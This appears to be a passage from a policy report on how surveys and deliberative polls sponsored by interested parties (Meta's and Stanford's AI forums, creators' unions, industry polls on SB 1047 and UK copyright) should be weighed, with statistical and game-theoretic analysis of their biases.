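Meta has worked with the Stanford lab for several years. After a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, they held one on AI chatbots in 2023 with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 controls (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, whether they should draw on a user's past conversations, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Meta helped design the forum, which also had an advisory committee.

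Chatbots have changed so much since 2023 that the answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the way opinion moved is still relevant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it, and that the views of users and non-users ended up closer together.

This result suited Meta, which sells AI products and helped to design the forum, though that doesn't make it false. People who know little about a technology may fear things it doesn't do, and information would reassure them, but so would a briefing that left out serious risks. The control group doesn't help to separate these explanations, because its members received no briefing. Comparing the two groups shows that the package of reading, talking and listening to experts changed opinions, but not which part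 did so or whether the material was fair.

The lab and Meta later held a forum on wearable AI devices such as smart glasses, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. People in both countries strongly supported letting users control when a device records. Americans preferred to leave most other decisions to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred the government to set rules for public places, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

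### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

In November 2025 the lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum, a larger collaboration with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. It covered AI agents, including those that buy things on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. If about half came from each country, the margin of error for each was about 6 percentage points.

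The companies had a large part in setting the agenda. At the launch, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the subject as questions "the AI industry is considering". It also promised the companies better "product market fit", meaning products that more people want. The two guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should release agents that can spend a user's money, or who should pay when one makes an expensive mistake. Participants could have raised these points in discussion, but the poll could report percentages only for points in the questionnaire.

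Outside reviewers, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics in India and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefings for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also served on the expert panels, and the Collective Intelligence Project was already advising the forum. Participants may therefore have heard from fewer independent voices than the list suggests. Neither Stanford nor Meta says in its account of the forum who paid for it.

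According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted an agent to ask about their cultural norms rather than assume them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred being asked to having the agent infer their culture from their location or language.

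The finding on riskier tasks resembles the polls on data centres, in which people were more willing to accept a centre when the question included a safeguard. It would be more useful to a company if participants had to weigh the safeguard against its drawbacks. Someone who wants to approve every payment may change their mind after the tenth request in a day. The preference for asking users about their culture is more useful because participants preferred this design to another workable one that needs less effort from the user.

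None of the companies names a product it changed because of the forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", including security and privacy. If a result only confirms what a company had already planned, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have listened to a different one. Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, said its forums help "inform how we innovate", but gave no example. The companies may have made changes without announcing them. To show that the forum influenced a product, they would have to publish what they had planned beforehand, which few companies would want competitors to see.

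### Surveys of a company's own users

AI companies can also question their customers directly, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting a national sample. Anthropic, for example, has interviewed users of its chatbot, Claude. Interviews allow follow-up questions and can uncover uses or complaints that the company hadn't thought to ask about in a questionnaire. Participants are also interviewed alone, so a group can't sway their answers.

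However, respondents have selected themselves twice, first by using the product and then by agreeing to talk about it. Suppose half of all adults use a chatbot, and 60% of users but only 20% of other adults would let an AI agent pay their bills. The figure for all adults is 40%. If keen users are three times as likely as other users to accept the company's invitation, the share of respondents in favour is

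(0.60 × 3) / (0.60 × 3 + 0.40) ≈ 82%

The company would then report twice the true level of public support, even if everyone answered honestly and the interviewer was perfectly neutral.

These surveys are still good evidence about what some customers want from a product, but poor evidence on rules that also protect other people, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's AI system or passers-by recorded by someone's smart glasses. The Meta forum on chatbots included people who had never used one. After the discussion, their attitudes moved closer to those of users, which suggests that part of the initial gap came from unfamiliarity. A survey of customers could not have measured that gap.

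### A questionnaire with arguments but no discussion

A deliberative poll takes participants hours and requires expert panels and a way to run the discussions. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, uses a less demanding format. In its 2025 survey, 1,202 adults read a briefing, rated arguments for and against each proposal, and then gave their own views. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material beforehand, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

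One proposal would require new AI programs to pass government-approved tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments on each side.

| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
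| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A faulty program wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 84% | Companies are already liable for harm | 62% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| AI treats minorities, older people and women worse | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

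After reading the arguments, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Many supporters saw merit in the arguments against it. In the first pair, for example, 83% found one argument convincing and 60% found the other convincing, so at least 43% must have found both convincing. Policymakers can also see which objection troubled people most. More than two thirds, including 69% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, saw some merit in the concern about biased officials. A law that gave the testing to independent bodies might partly address it. An ordinary poll that reported only the 79% would not have revealed this concern.

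The 79% also overstates enthusiasm. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, only 70% chose 6 or more, and 15% chose 5, which the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". So at least 9 of the 79 points came from people who rated the proposal no better than tolerable. Independents were less keen than supporters of either party, with 63% in favour and only 52% rating it 6 or more.

This format has two weaknesses compared with a deliberative poll. The researchers did not ask for people's views on the proposal before presenting the arguments, and they had no control group, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Respondents also couldn't ask about anything they didn't understand, whereas a participant in a deliberative poll could, for example, ask an expert what the tests would cost.

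One result suggests that the arguments may not have mattered much. The Program for Public Consultation gave no separate arguments for or against the next proposal, which would let the government audit AI programs already in use, but 78% favoured it, almost the same as for testing. Respondents may have applied the arguments they had just read, since the two proposals are similar. Asking a random half of the sample about audits before they read any arguments would have shown whether the arguments made a difference.

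### Whether the briefing decides the answer

Critics of deliberation can argue that a briefing influences people as a loaded question does, and has more space to do it. The Maryland questionnaire shows how this can happen even after experts from both sides have checked the text. Before presenting any arguments, it described the proposal by comparing AI testing with the testing of new drugs, a kind of regulation that most people accept. Opponents reject that comparison, and the first argument against the proposal was that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". The description therefore favoured supporters, and opponents had to argue against it.

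The examples were also uneven. Supporters could point to particular AI programs that had accused people of fraud, denied them medical treatment or rejected them for loans. The arguments against testing included no comparable example of a useful product that regulation had delayed or stopped. Opponents may have had no such example, in which case the imbalance would reflect the evidence. The researchers drew on opponents' own material, including papers by the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that criticised the European consumer survey, so they did not simply invent weak objections.

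Supporters of deliberative polls can reasonably reply that a briefing covers several arguments, so one slanted phrase matters less than it would in a single question. Participants can also ask the experts about whatever the briefing leaves out. The Stanford lab published its briefing materials for the Colorado deliberation, so critics can check them. The California Chamber of Commerce's pollster, by contrast, gave voters one hostile description of SB 1047 and no chance to question it.

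Involving experts does more to protect the content of a briefing than the choice of subject. An expert can correct a misleading claim about AI agents but can't add a proposal to the questionnaire. Checking the briefing for balance won't reveal a missing proposal either, because a briefing can be fair about two options when the public would have preferred a third.

Organisers could measure the effect of a briefing by having each side write its own version and assigning the two versions to different rooms at random. If the rooms ended up with similar opinions, it would be hard to blame the result on the briefing. The larger the gap between them, the more reason there would be to distrust the result. This test needs a larger forum than the one on Colorado's law, which had 202 people. With only about 100 people for each version, a gap of less than roughly 14 points in the final answers could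 be due to chance.

### Volunteers and people who refuse

Joining a deliberative poll takes much more effort than answering a questionnaire, so refusals could cause more bias. People who dislike talking to strangers will probably decline. A forum about AI held over video and moderated by software may also put off the people who most distrust the technology. If it does, Bethlehem's formula implies that the forum will overstate how favourable the public is to AI, however good the discussion.

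The control group doesn't solve this problem. Organisers divide recruits at random, so the deliberators and controls should be alike, but everyone in both groups agreed to take part. Comparing them therefore reveals nothing about people who ignored the invitation. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a forum with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The deliberators and controls matched on demographic traits and attitudes to AI, but the institute calls the sample representative only by gender. Such a forum can give a fair estimate of how discussion changes attendees' views and still be a poor guide to what Nigerians or Turks think.

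People rarely drop out of a deliberative poll once they have started. Of the 1,545 participants in Meta's chatbot forum, 1,529 completed both questionnaires. Most of the self-selection therefore happens when people decide whether to join.

Paying participants helps to bring in people with no interest in AI. Organisers can also check the sample by including a question from a national probability survey in the first questionnaire. If 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI but only 35% of the deliberators are, the sample is too friendly to AI. A match would be reassuring but would not prove that the sample was sound, because people who declined to take part might have started with the same opinions but reacted differently to the arguments.

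The Maryland survey took about 20 minutes online and drew on opt-in panels, but its response rate was only 7.9%. Its researchers have repeated the format many times, and the rate has stayed low. In October 2026, Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* reported on surveys in competitive congressional districts, including one in Colorado, with response rates of 8% to 9%. Shorter sessions make it easier to take part, but it is still necessary to ask who didn't.

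### How groups sway their members

Discussion can also change opinions for bad reasons. People may agree with a speaker because they sound confident, or go along with the majority to avoid an argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they deliberate together. Goyal and colleagues cite a later review of 80 papers, in which discussion increased polarisation in about half and reduced it in the rest.

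Deliberative polls reduce the risk by mixing people at random, and the results don't suggest that groups always push their members towards agreement. In Meta's 2022 forum, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, opinions became more alike on 40 of 44 questions, but this also happened on nearly all questions in the control group, which held no discussions. The typical fall in variance, a measure of disagreement, was 9.3% among deliberators and 5.8% among controls.

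*DeliberationBench* (2026), citing research by Fishkin and colleagues, reports that party differences on complicated policies can also narrow after deliberation, though this is less likely when an issue has become a symbol of political identity. Fishkin invented the method and runs the lab that promotes it, so he has an interest in these findings too. AI policy looks like a good candidate for such narrowing, because few Americans yet tie their views on matters such as algorithmic impact assessments to their political identity.

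Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 forum that Stanford held with 38 American colleges and other institutions to find out what predicts a change of opinion. The 617 participants discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic policy in 116 rooms. An AI model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples, or introduced new ideas. The researchers compared these ratings with the change in each room's average opinion, adjusting for its starting opinion, the topic and the number of statements.

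Support voiced in the room was the strongest predictor. It was scored from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), and a room that scored half a point higher ended up about 0.8 points more favourable on the 0–10 opinion scale. The difference was about 0.6 points among people who had said nothing about the proposal, who made up 28% of a room on average. This second result is an important check because a speaker who praises a proposal may have already changed their mind while reading the briefing, whereas the silent members' opinions had no effect on the score.

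The link was stronger in rooms where people backed up their statements, while introducing new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. But the AI model scored statements on whether they included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", not on whether the argument was sound. A story about a bank's AI wrongly refusing someone a loan would score well even if such errors were extremely rare. The result is therefore compatible both with people learning from evidence and with people overreacting to a vivid case. The study also doesn't prove that the statements caused the change, since the 2021 forum had no control group and the researchers did not choose what anyone said.

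If people in the same room influence one another, chance plays a larger part in the result than the number of participants suggests. As with weighting, statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people in a room and r is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between rooms. With 10 people in a room and r assumed, for illustration, to be 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. The 202 national participants in the deliberation on Colorado's law would give as much precision as about 139 independent people, and the 52 Coloradans as much as about 36. The margin of error would rise from 7 to about 8 points for the national group and from 14 to about 16 points for the Coloradans. Adding rooms would reduce these margins much more than adding people to each room.

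### When a sponsor ignores the result

A government or company can hold a deliberative poll and then do what it had already planned. Neither the Colorado deliberation nor the company forums had any power to decide. Participants have reason to care whether the organiser intends to use the result, because they give up several hours for the discussion.

Defenders can point out that an advisory poll may be useful even if its sponsor ignores it. Once the findings are public, a journalist or a rival company can use them, and the sponsor has to explain itself if its product contradicts them. That pressure is weak when the findings are vague, because almost any AI company could claim to offer transparency and user control. A company whose agent guesses a user's background from their location would find it much harder to claim that its product fits the finding on cultural norms.

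Before the forum, a sponsor could name the decision that the result will inform and promise to publish its reasons if it decides against the participants' advice. Outsiders could then compare the decision with the advice, which they could not do in Colorado or with the six companies. The promise would not oblige a company to build a product that doesn't work, or a legislature to pass a law on the advice of 202 people.

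Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three cases in California, Kentucky and Colorado that Americans seem ready to take part in such exercises and accept the results, but also raises questions about representativeness and accountability. However, people who accept the outcome of a local assembly may have heard about the assembly for months, while most people affected by an AI law would never learn that a few hundred others had deliberated on it. If the discussion had changed the participants' minds, a legislator who followed their advice could face voters who still held the participants' original view.

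## How much an interested source can tell

An official weighing a union's survey, a trade body's poll and a national survey has to decide how far each result should change their estimate of the facts, which is a question of accuracy, and how much say the respondents should have in the policy, which is a question of fairness. A survey can deserve little weight on one and much on the other. The Society of Authors' survey can't show how many translators have lost work, but translators may still have a special claim to be heard because their livelihoods are at stake.

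### The cases compared

| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Sample | Wording | What the sponsor published | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, 2024 | Wants consent and payment for AI training | 787 volunteers, 78 of them translators | Unknown | Percentages, without numbers for each trade | Some translators and illustrators believe AI has cost them work |
| UK copyright consultation | Government preferred the opt-out plan | 11,520 volunteers, mostly from the creative side | Four options, with template answers in circulation | Counts and a summary of the arguments | Organised opposition, and practical faults in the plan |
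| "Brave New World?" (the 99%) | Five creators' organisations campaigning on copyright | About 10,000 replies to separate surveys | Unknown for the 99% | A report that pools the surveys | Creators assume that AI companies have copied their work |
| CCIA poll | Wants a copyright exception | 500 people in British AI, found by unknown means | Two claims in one question, and a demanding version of the transparency rule | A press release | Some people in the industry expect a strict rule to cause delays |
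| Public First for Microsoft | Microsoft would gain from an exception | Over 1,000 firms from online panels, too many of them large | Careful on data mining, loose on "legal risks" | A full report with definitions | Some firms that mine data worry about the law |
| California Chamber of Commerce on SB 1047 | Opposed the bill | 1,005 likely voters online | Opponents' case only | A memo with the questions | How voters react to the opponents' description |
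| AIPI with Dean Ball on SB 1047 | Campaigns for regulation, but worked with a critic | 1,018 likely voters from web panels | Both sides' arguments | Three versions of the result | A majority that shrinks as voters hear more |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | None in any bill | 1,320 US citizens from a probability panel | Short and general | Full results and methods | The general mood of American citizens |
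| Industry-Wide Forum | Six companies with an interest in AI agents | 503 recruits in the US and India | Briefings that outsiders checked, on an agenda the companies helped set | Findings, but not who paid | What people think of the offered proposals after discussion |

The sponsors made different mistakes. The sample is the weakest part of the creators' surveys, the wording was the main problem in California, and Public First's worst mistake was scaling up its result. An official who has learned to spot loaded questions could still miss the problems with sampling and scaling up.

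A survey organisation's lack of stake in the result helps with accuracy, but it doesn't make the survey relevant. Annenberg's survey is probably the most accurate in the table, but it contains nothing about translators.

### Ten thousand replies or twenty-five

Statisticians judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. This equals the squared bias plus the variance, which measures the chance variation between samples. More replies reduce the variance but not the bias, though campaigners often present the number of replies as a reason to trust the result.

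Take a self-selected survey with 10,000 replies and a bias of 10 percentage points, on a question that divides people about evenly. Its mean squared error is roughly

0.10² + (0.50 × 0.50) / 10,000 = 0.010025

A simple random sample of n people has no bias if everyone answers, so its mean squared error is 0.25 / n. The two errors are equal when n is 0.25 / 0.010025, or about 25. A random sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide for the result to be useful.

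With the same 10-point bias, 100 replies are as informative as a random sample of 20, and 10,000 or even a million replies are only as informative as a random sample of 25. If the bias were 1 point, 10,000 replies would be as informative as a random sample of 2,000. An organisation therefore gains far more by halving its bias than by sending out twice as many surveys.

A survey error of ten percentage points is realistic. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys of Covid-19 vaccination with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points. Chance could not easily explain the error in 29 of the surveys, and 24 of those overestimated the vaccination rate.

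### What the vaccine surveys got wrong

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the health authorities' count of first Covid-19 vaccine doses. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses per wave was off by 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

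Bradley and colleagues split the error into three parts:

error = correlation × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of replies, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The correlation is between replying to the survey and giving a particular answer. This is another form of Bethlehem's formula, and it shows that even a small correlation can produce a large error in a big survey. With roughly 255 million American adults and 250,000 replies, the square root in the formula is about 32. On a yes-or-no question with σ near 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points.

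Weighting did not make either large survey accurate. Facebook's survey underrepresented people without degrees by nearly 20 percentage points and was not weighted by education. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its results were still badly wrong. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people with no internet at home.

The errors were only a few points in January and grew later, so both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A biased survey may therefore fail to measure even change correctly. Nobody was using these surveys to campaign, so errors this large can occur without an interested sponsor.

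A member survey has an advantage here because its population is small. For 78 replies from 900 translators, the square root is about 3.2 instead of 32. If translators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply, the Society's figure was about 20 points too high, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. With the same correlation, 600 replies would reduce the error to about 4 points. More replies therefore help when they come from most of the group, so a union that hears from two thirds of a small trade has much better evidence than a campaign that hears from 10,000 people out of millions.

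An official may also know which way a survey leans without knowing how far. The California Chamber's question was so hostile to SB 1047 that its figure of 28% support is close to a minimum, and the 77% in a poll by a co-sponsor of the bill is close to a maximum. That range is too wide to settle much, but it does rule out hardly any voters supporting the bill.

### Why interested advice becomes vague

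Economists have studied the same problem by asking what a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who has a stake in the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact that the decision-maker does not, and who can send any message without penalty. Both know how far their aims differ.

Suppose the share of illustrators who have lost work is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A minister wants to match the level of support to the true share. The illustrators' union, which knows the share, wants the minister to act as if it were 10 points higher. If the minister believed exact figures, the union would report a figure 10 points too high. The minister would expect this and subtract 10, the union would then add 20, and soon the minister could learn nothing from exact figures.

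The union can still credibly give a rough report. If it reports only whether the share is below or above 30%, the minister acts on the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. When the true share is exactly 30%, the union wants the minister to act on 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. Below 30% it does better with the low report and above 30% with the high one, so it has no reason to lie. If the two sides' aims differed by 5 points, the union could credibly use three ranges, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If they differed by 25 points or more, the minister could learn nothing from the union's report.

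A press release issued without the questionnaire comes close to this model, because nobody can check it. A minister who reads in one that 36% of translators have lost work should probably take it to mean "quite a few translators" rather than as a precise figure.

Consulting several advisers should help, and in some versions of the model it reveals all the information. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested this in a laboratory experiment where full information was possible in theory. They found that advisers exaggerated, the people they advised used different rules of thumb to interpret them, and usually only part of the information got through.

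### When rivals bring out the facts

Decision-makers can learn more from interested advisers if the advisers can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when rivalry between such advisers reveals the truth. As *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party that knows it wants it known. The decision-maker doesn't need to be clever, because a rival will supply whatever the first party leaves out. Something similar happened with SB 1047, where the text of the bill was public, so Senator Wiener could point out that the Chamber's poll had misdescribed it.

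In the copyright dispute, the people who want the facts made public often don't have them. AI companies know what is in their training data, and a publisher knows why it stopped hiring a translator, but neither has much reason to disclose it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which rivalry leaves customers knowing less. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work for them. Each company can let customers find out whether its own drug suits them, or stay silent. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of customers, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If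 each company could test the other's drug, customers would find out about both.

Surveys of small trades have a similar weakness. Microsoft can't draw a random sample of the Society of Authors' members because the Society holds the list, and the Society can't survey Microsoft's customers either. Each can question the other's figures but can't replace them.

A sponsor might also commission several polls and publish only the most favourable. If the polls all use the same wording, the gain is small. For example, if true support is 50% and the sponsor polls five random samples of 500 people, the highest result will on average be about 2.6 points too high. Trying five different wordings could gain far more, since the wording of the SB 1047 polls seems to have moved support by more than 30 points. A rival can criticise the published question but won't know that the sponsor tried four others.

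Some groups can't afford a survey, which makes silence hard to interpret. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model advisers who may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose an official thinks it 50% likely that AI has done widespread harm in a trade. A survey would find such harm 80% of the time if it exists and 20% if it doesn't, and the trade's organisation publishes only if it finds harm. If the organisation publishes nothing, the official can't tell whether it found no harm or never ran a survey.

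| Chance that the organisation ran a survey | Official's estimate before the silence | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (rich organisation) | 50% | 25% |
| 10% (poor organisation) | 50% | 48% |

If a trade body can easily afford a survey but reports no problem, that is strong evidence that its members don't have one. Silence means almost nothing when the body is too poor to run a survey, and an official who ignores this difference will conclude that the poorest workers have no problem.

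Kartik and colleagues also found that adding an adviser, even one with opposing aims, can leave the decision-maker worse informed. If releasing evidence is costly, an organisation may keep back moderately favourable results because it expects the other side's evidence to correct the decision-maker's view anyway. If hiding evidence instead costs money or damages an organisation's reputation, each extra adviser encourages the others to disclose.

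There is still a good argument for hearing opposed advocates. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider a decision-maker who must pay people to look for evidence, can't see how hard they look, and can reward them only according to the final decision. If a single neutral investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, the decision is the same as if they had found nothing, so it is hard to reward them for the extra work. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking.

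In that model the decision-maker hires both advocates. In disputes over AI each side pays for its own evidence, so Microsoft can pay for a survey of a thousand firms and an economic model, while the Society of Authors has a survey of 78 translators. People who would gain a little from cheaper translations have no advocate. In *Seeking Information*, Swank (2000) argues that reputation and penalties for lying don't always keep interested parties honest, and that governments can set up public agencies to gather the facts. The ONS, for example, has asked about copyright and AI adoption, though no official survey has yet asked translators about lost commissions.

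### Findings that hurt the sponsor

Interested sources can be very informative when they report something they would rather not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. This ratio can be large for an unwelcome result, because an interested source is unlikely to report one if the claim is false.

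Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that most illustrators have lost work to AI. A neutral survey gets the right answer 80% of the time. A union's survey leans towards finding losses, so it finds that most illustrators have lost work 95% of the time when that is true and 70% when it is false.

| Result | Chance if losses are widespread | Chance if they are not | Official's estimate afterwards |
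|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral survey finds widespread losses | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Union's survey finds widespread losses | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Neutral survey does not | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Union's survey does not | 5% | 30% | 14% |

The union's expected answer moves the official's estimate by only 8 points, because the union would probably have given it anyway. An unwelcome answer moves it by 36 points, more than the same answer from a neutral source. This holds even if the union publishes a tenth of its unwelcome results, as long as it suppresses them equally often in both cases. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, used similar reasoning to explain why a politician might sensibly consult a biased adviser.

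Surveys rarely produce findings that their sponsors dislike, and sponsors seldom put such findings in a headline. Two examples are the lukewarm support for an AI licence in ALCS's tables and the many unsure voters in AIPI's July questionnaire. These findings deserve more trust than the figures the two organisations promoted, but outsiders know about them only because both published their full results.

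Readers can easily misjudge what a sponsor wants, however. In the DACS survey, for example, the artists who were unsure helped DACS's case for disclosure.

### The case for giving affected groups more say

Fairness could still justify giving affected people extra weight. Their best argument concerns who bears the loss. Suppose a policy costs 900 translators £5,000 a year each and saves 55 million adults 5p each on books. In a poll where people vote in their own financial interest, the public wins by about 60,000 to one. Yet the translators lose £4.5 million and the public gains £2.75 million. Counting votes gives the wrong answer even in money, and most people would add that £5,000 means more to one translator than 5p does to each of 100,000 readers.

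Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Some also argue that people with more at stake should have more say. On that view, a national poll is unfair to translators because it gives their answers the same weight as those of people who will never notice the policy.

Affected people also know the work. A translator can explain which errors a machine makes and how long they take to fix, which a random sample of adults could not. This knowledge can make the evidence more accurate, which is a reason to give more weight to respondents' written answers than to counts of ticked boxes.

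The remaining argument is that interested organisations care more. Unlike a simple majority vote, lobbying takes account of how strongly people feel. In a book review, the Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives the example of two people who want something very much and three who oppose it only a little. In interest-group politics the two will win, which many people would think fair.

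Surveys are a poor way to measure strength of feeling, though. *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* explains that each person in a large survey has only a tiny influence on the result and so is tempted to exaggerate. Readers discount the extreme answers, which tempts people to exaggerate further. For large surveys, Kawamura advises ignoring how strongly people claim to feel and counting only the yes and no answers. That deals with exaggeration but not with self-selection. Equity's ballot is better evidence because its high turnout left less room for self-selection.

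### The case against

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, makes the classic argument against giving organised groups more weight. A small group with a lot at stake organises easily, because each member gains enough to justify the effort. A large group whose members each have little at stake usually doesn't organise, even if its total stake is bigger. If the policy in the example saved each adult 10p instead of 5p, the public would gain £5.5 million and the translators would still lose £4.5 million. But no reader would spend ten minutes on a consultation to save 10p, so ministers would hear only from translators and wrongly conclude that the policy would do more harm than good.

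On this view, an interested organisation's survey already has an advantage, because the organisation has chosen the subject, paid for the questions and sent the results to officials, while the unorganised public has done none of these things. Giving the survey extra weight would count that advantage twice.

Olson's reasoning also applies within the affected group. Freelancers who never joined a union, or who have already left the trade, may have lost the most but are the least likely to appear in a union's survey. Giving the survey extra weight therefore favours the best-organised workers, who are not necessarily the worst hit.

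Supporters of extra weight have a good reply: the other side is even better organised. A handful of AI companies have far more at stake per member than 900 translators do, so Olson's theory predicts that ministers will hear most from the companies. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, also note that researchers commonly find business and upper-class interests better represented in policy-making. If so, extra attention to a union may only bring it level with the companies. But this reply justifies helping the weaker party in a particular dispute, and creators backed by national newspapers, as in Britain, won't always be the weaker party.

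### Where the two sides part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Both sides could agree that a policy should go ahead if it does more good than harm, and disagree only about how many translators have lost work, how much they have lost, and what everyone else would gain. A self-selected survey can't supply those numbers. The fairness argument from stakes therefore depends on the figures these surveys measure worst, and giving the respondents more weight doesn't make those figures more accurate.

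Like the translators, the 500 AI developers in the CCIA poll would lose out under a rule, know the work and probably feel strongly. Someone who would give extra weight to the translators but not to the developers must therefore have another reason, perhaps that translators are poorer, or that they stand to lose a living they already have while the developers stand to lose a gain they hope for. People can reasonably disagree about whether an existing livelihood deserves more protection than an equal benefit to somebody else, and no survey of either group will settle that.

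Many creators object to AI training because their work belongs to them. If an author has a right to refuse it, the right is as strong when 10% of authors want to use it as when 96% do, and a campaign for it needs no survey. If authors have no such right, and the government may weigh their losses against other people's gains, the size of the losses matters a great deal and a poor estimate can do real damage. Creators' organisations argue from both rights and losses, often in the same document. Officials cannot answer the claim about rights by counting consultation responses, or the claim about losses by appealing to fairness.

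## How governments and AI companies can combine the sources

Officials will learn more from a union's survey, a company's poll and a national sample if they decide what they need to know before reading any of them. They can then work through seven steps:

1. Write down the factual claim on which the decision depends, with a number that would change the decision. "AI is harming translators" is too vague to check.
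2. Choose the kind of source that could establish the claim. A union can show that a harm exists, but only a sound sample can show how common it is.
3. Ask every sponsor for the questionnaire, the invitation, a description of who received it, the response rate, the full results and the name of whoever paid. If a sponsor refuses, use its survey only as a sign that the problem may exist.
4. Look for a figure from a sponsor with the opposite interest, and for an official one.
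5. Judge which way each figure is likely to be wrong, and work out how large the error would have to be to change the decision.
6. Commission the missing evidence if it could change the decision and costs less than a mistake would.
7. Publish the decision with a note on how much each source counted, and why.

The fourth and fifth steps use triangulation, which means answering one question from several sources whose errors have different causes. Suppose a translators' union reports that 36% of its members have lost work to AI, and an association of translation agencies puts the figure at 8%. The truth probably lies between them, because the union has reason to overstate the losses and the agencies to understate them. A second union reporting 40% would add much less, because its survey probably errs in the same direction as the first.

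### What existing rules require

British rules cover parts of this procedure. Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 consultation principles, departments should state how many responses they received and explain how these informed the policy. They should do so within 12 weeks or explain the delay. After the copyright consultation, ministers took more than nine months to publish even outline results. The principles include no method for handling template letters or judging a survey that an organisation submits as evidence.

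The Treasury's Green Book sets standard methods for impact assessments, such as how to compare costs now with benefits later. The economist Ruth Towse, in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, points out that analysts still choose which effects to count and which figures to use, and that they could manipulate these choices for political purposes. An outside body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, reviewed the government's first assessment of the copyright options. According to the UK Government, the law did not require a further review of the March 2026 assessment, so nobody outside government had to check the claim that 99% of creators had their work scraped.

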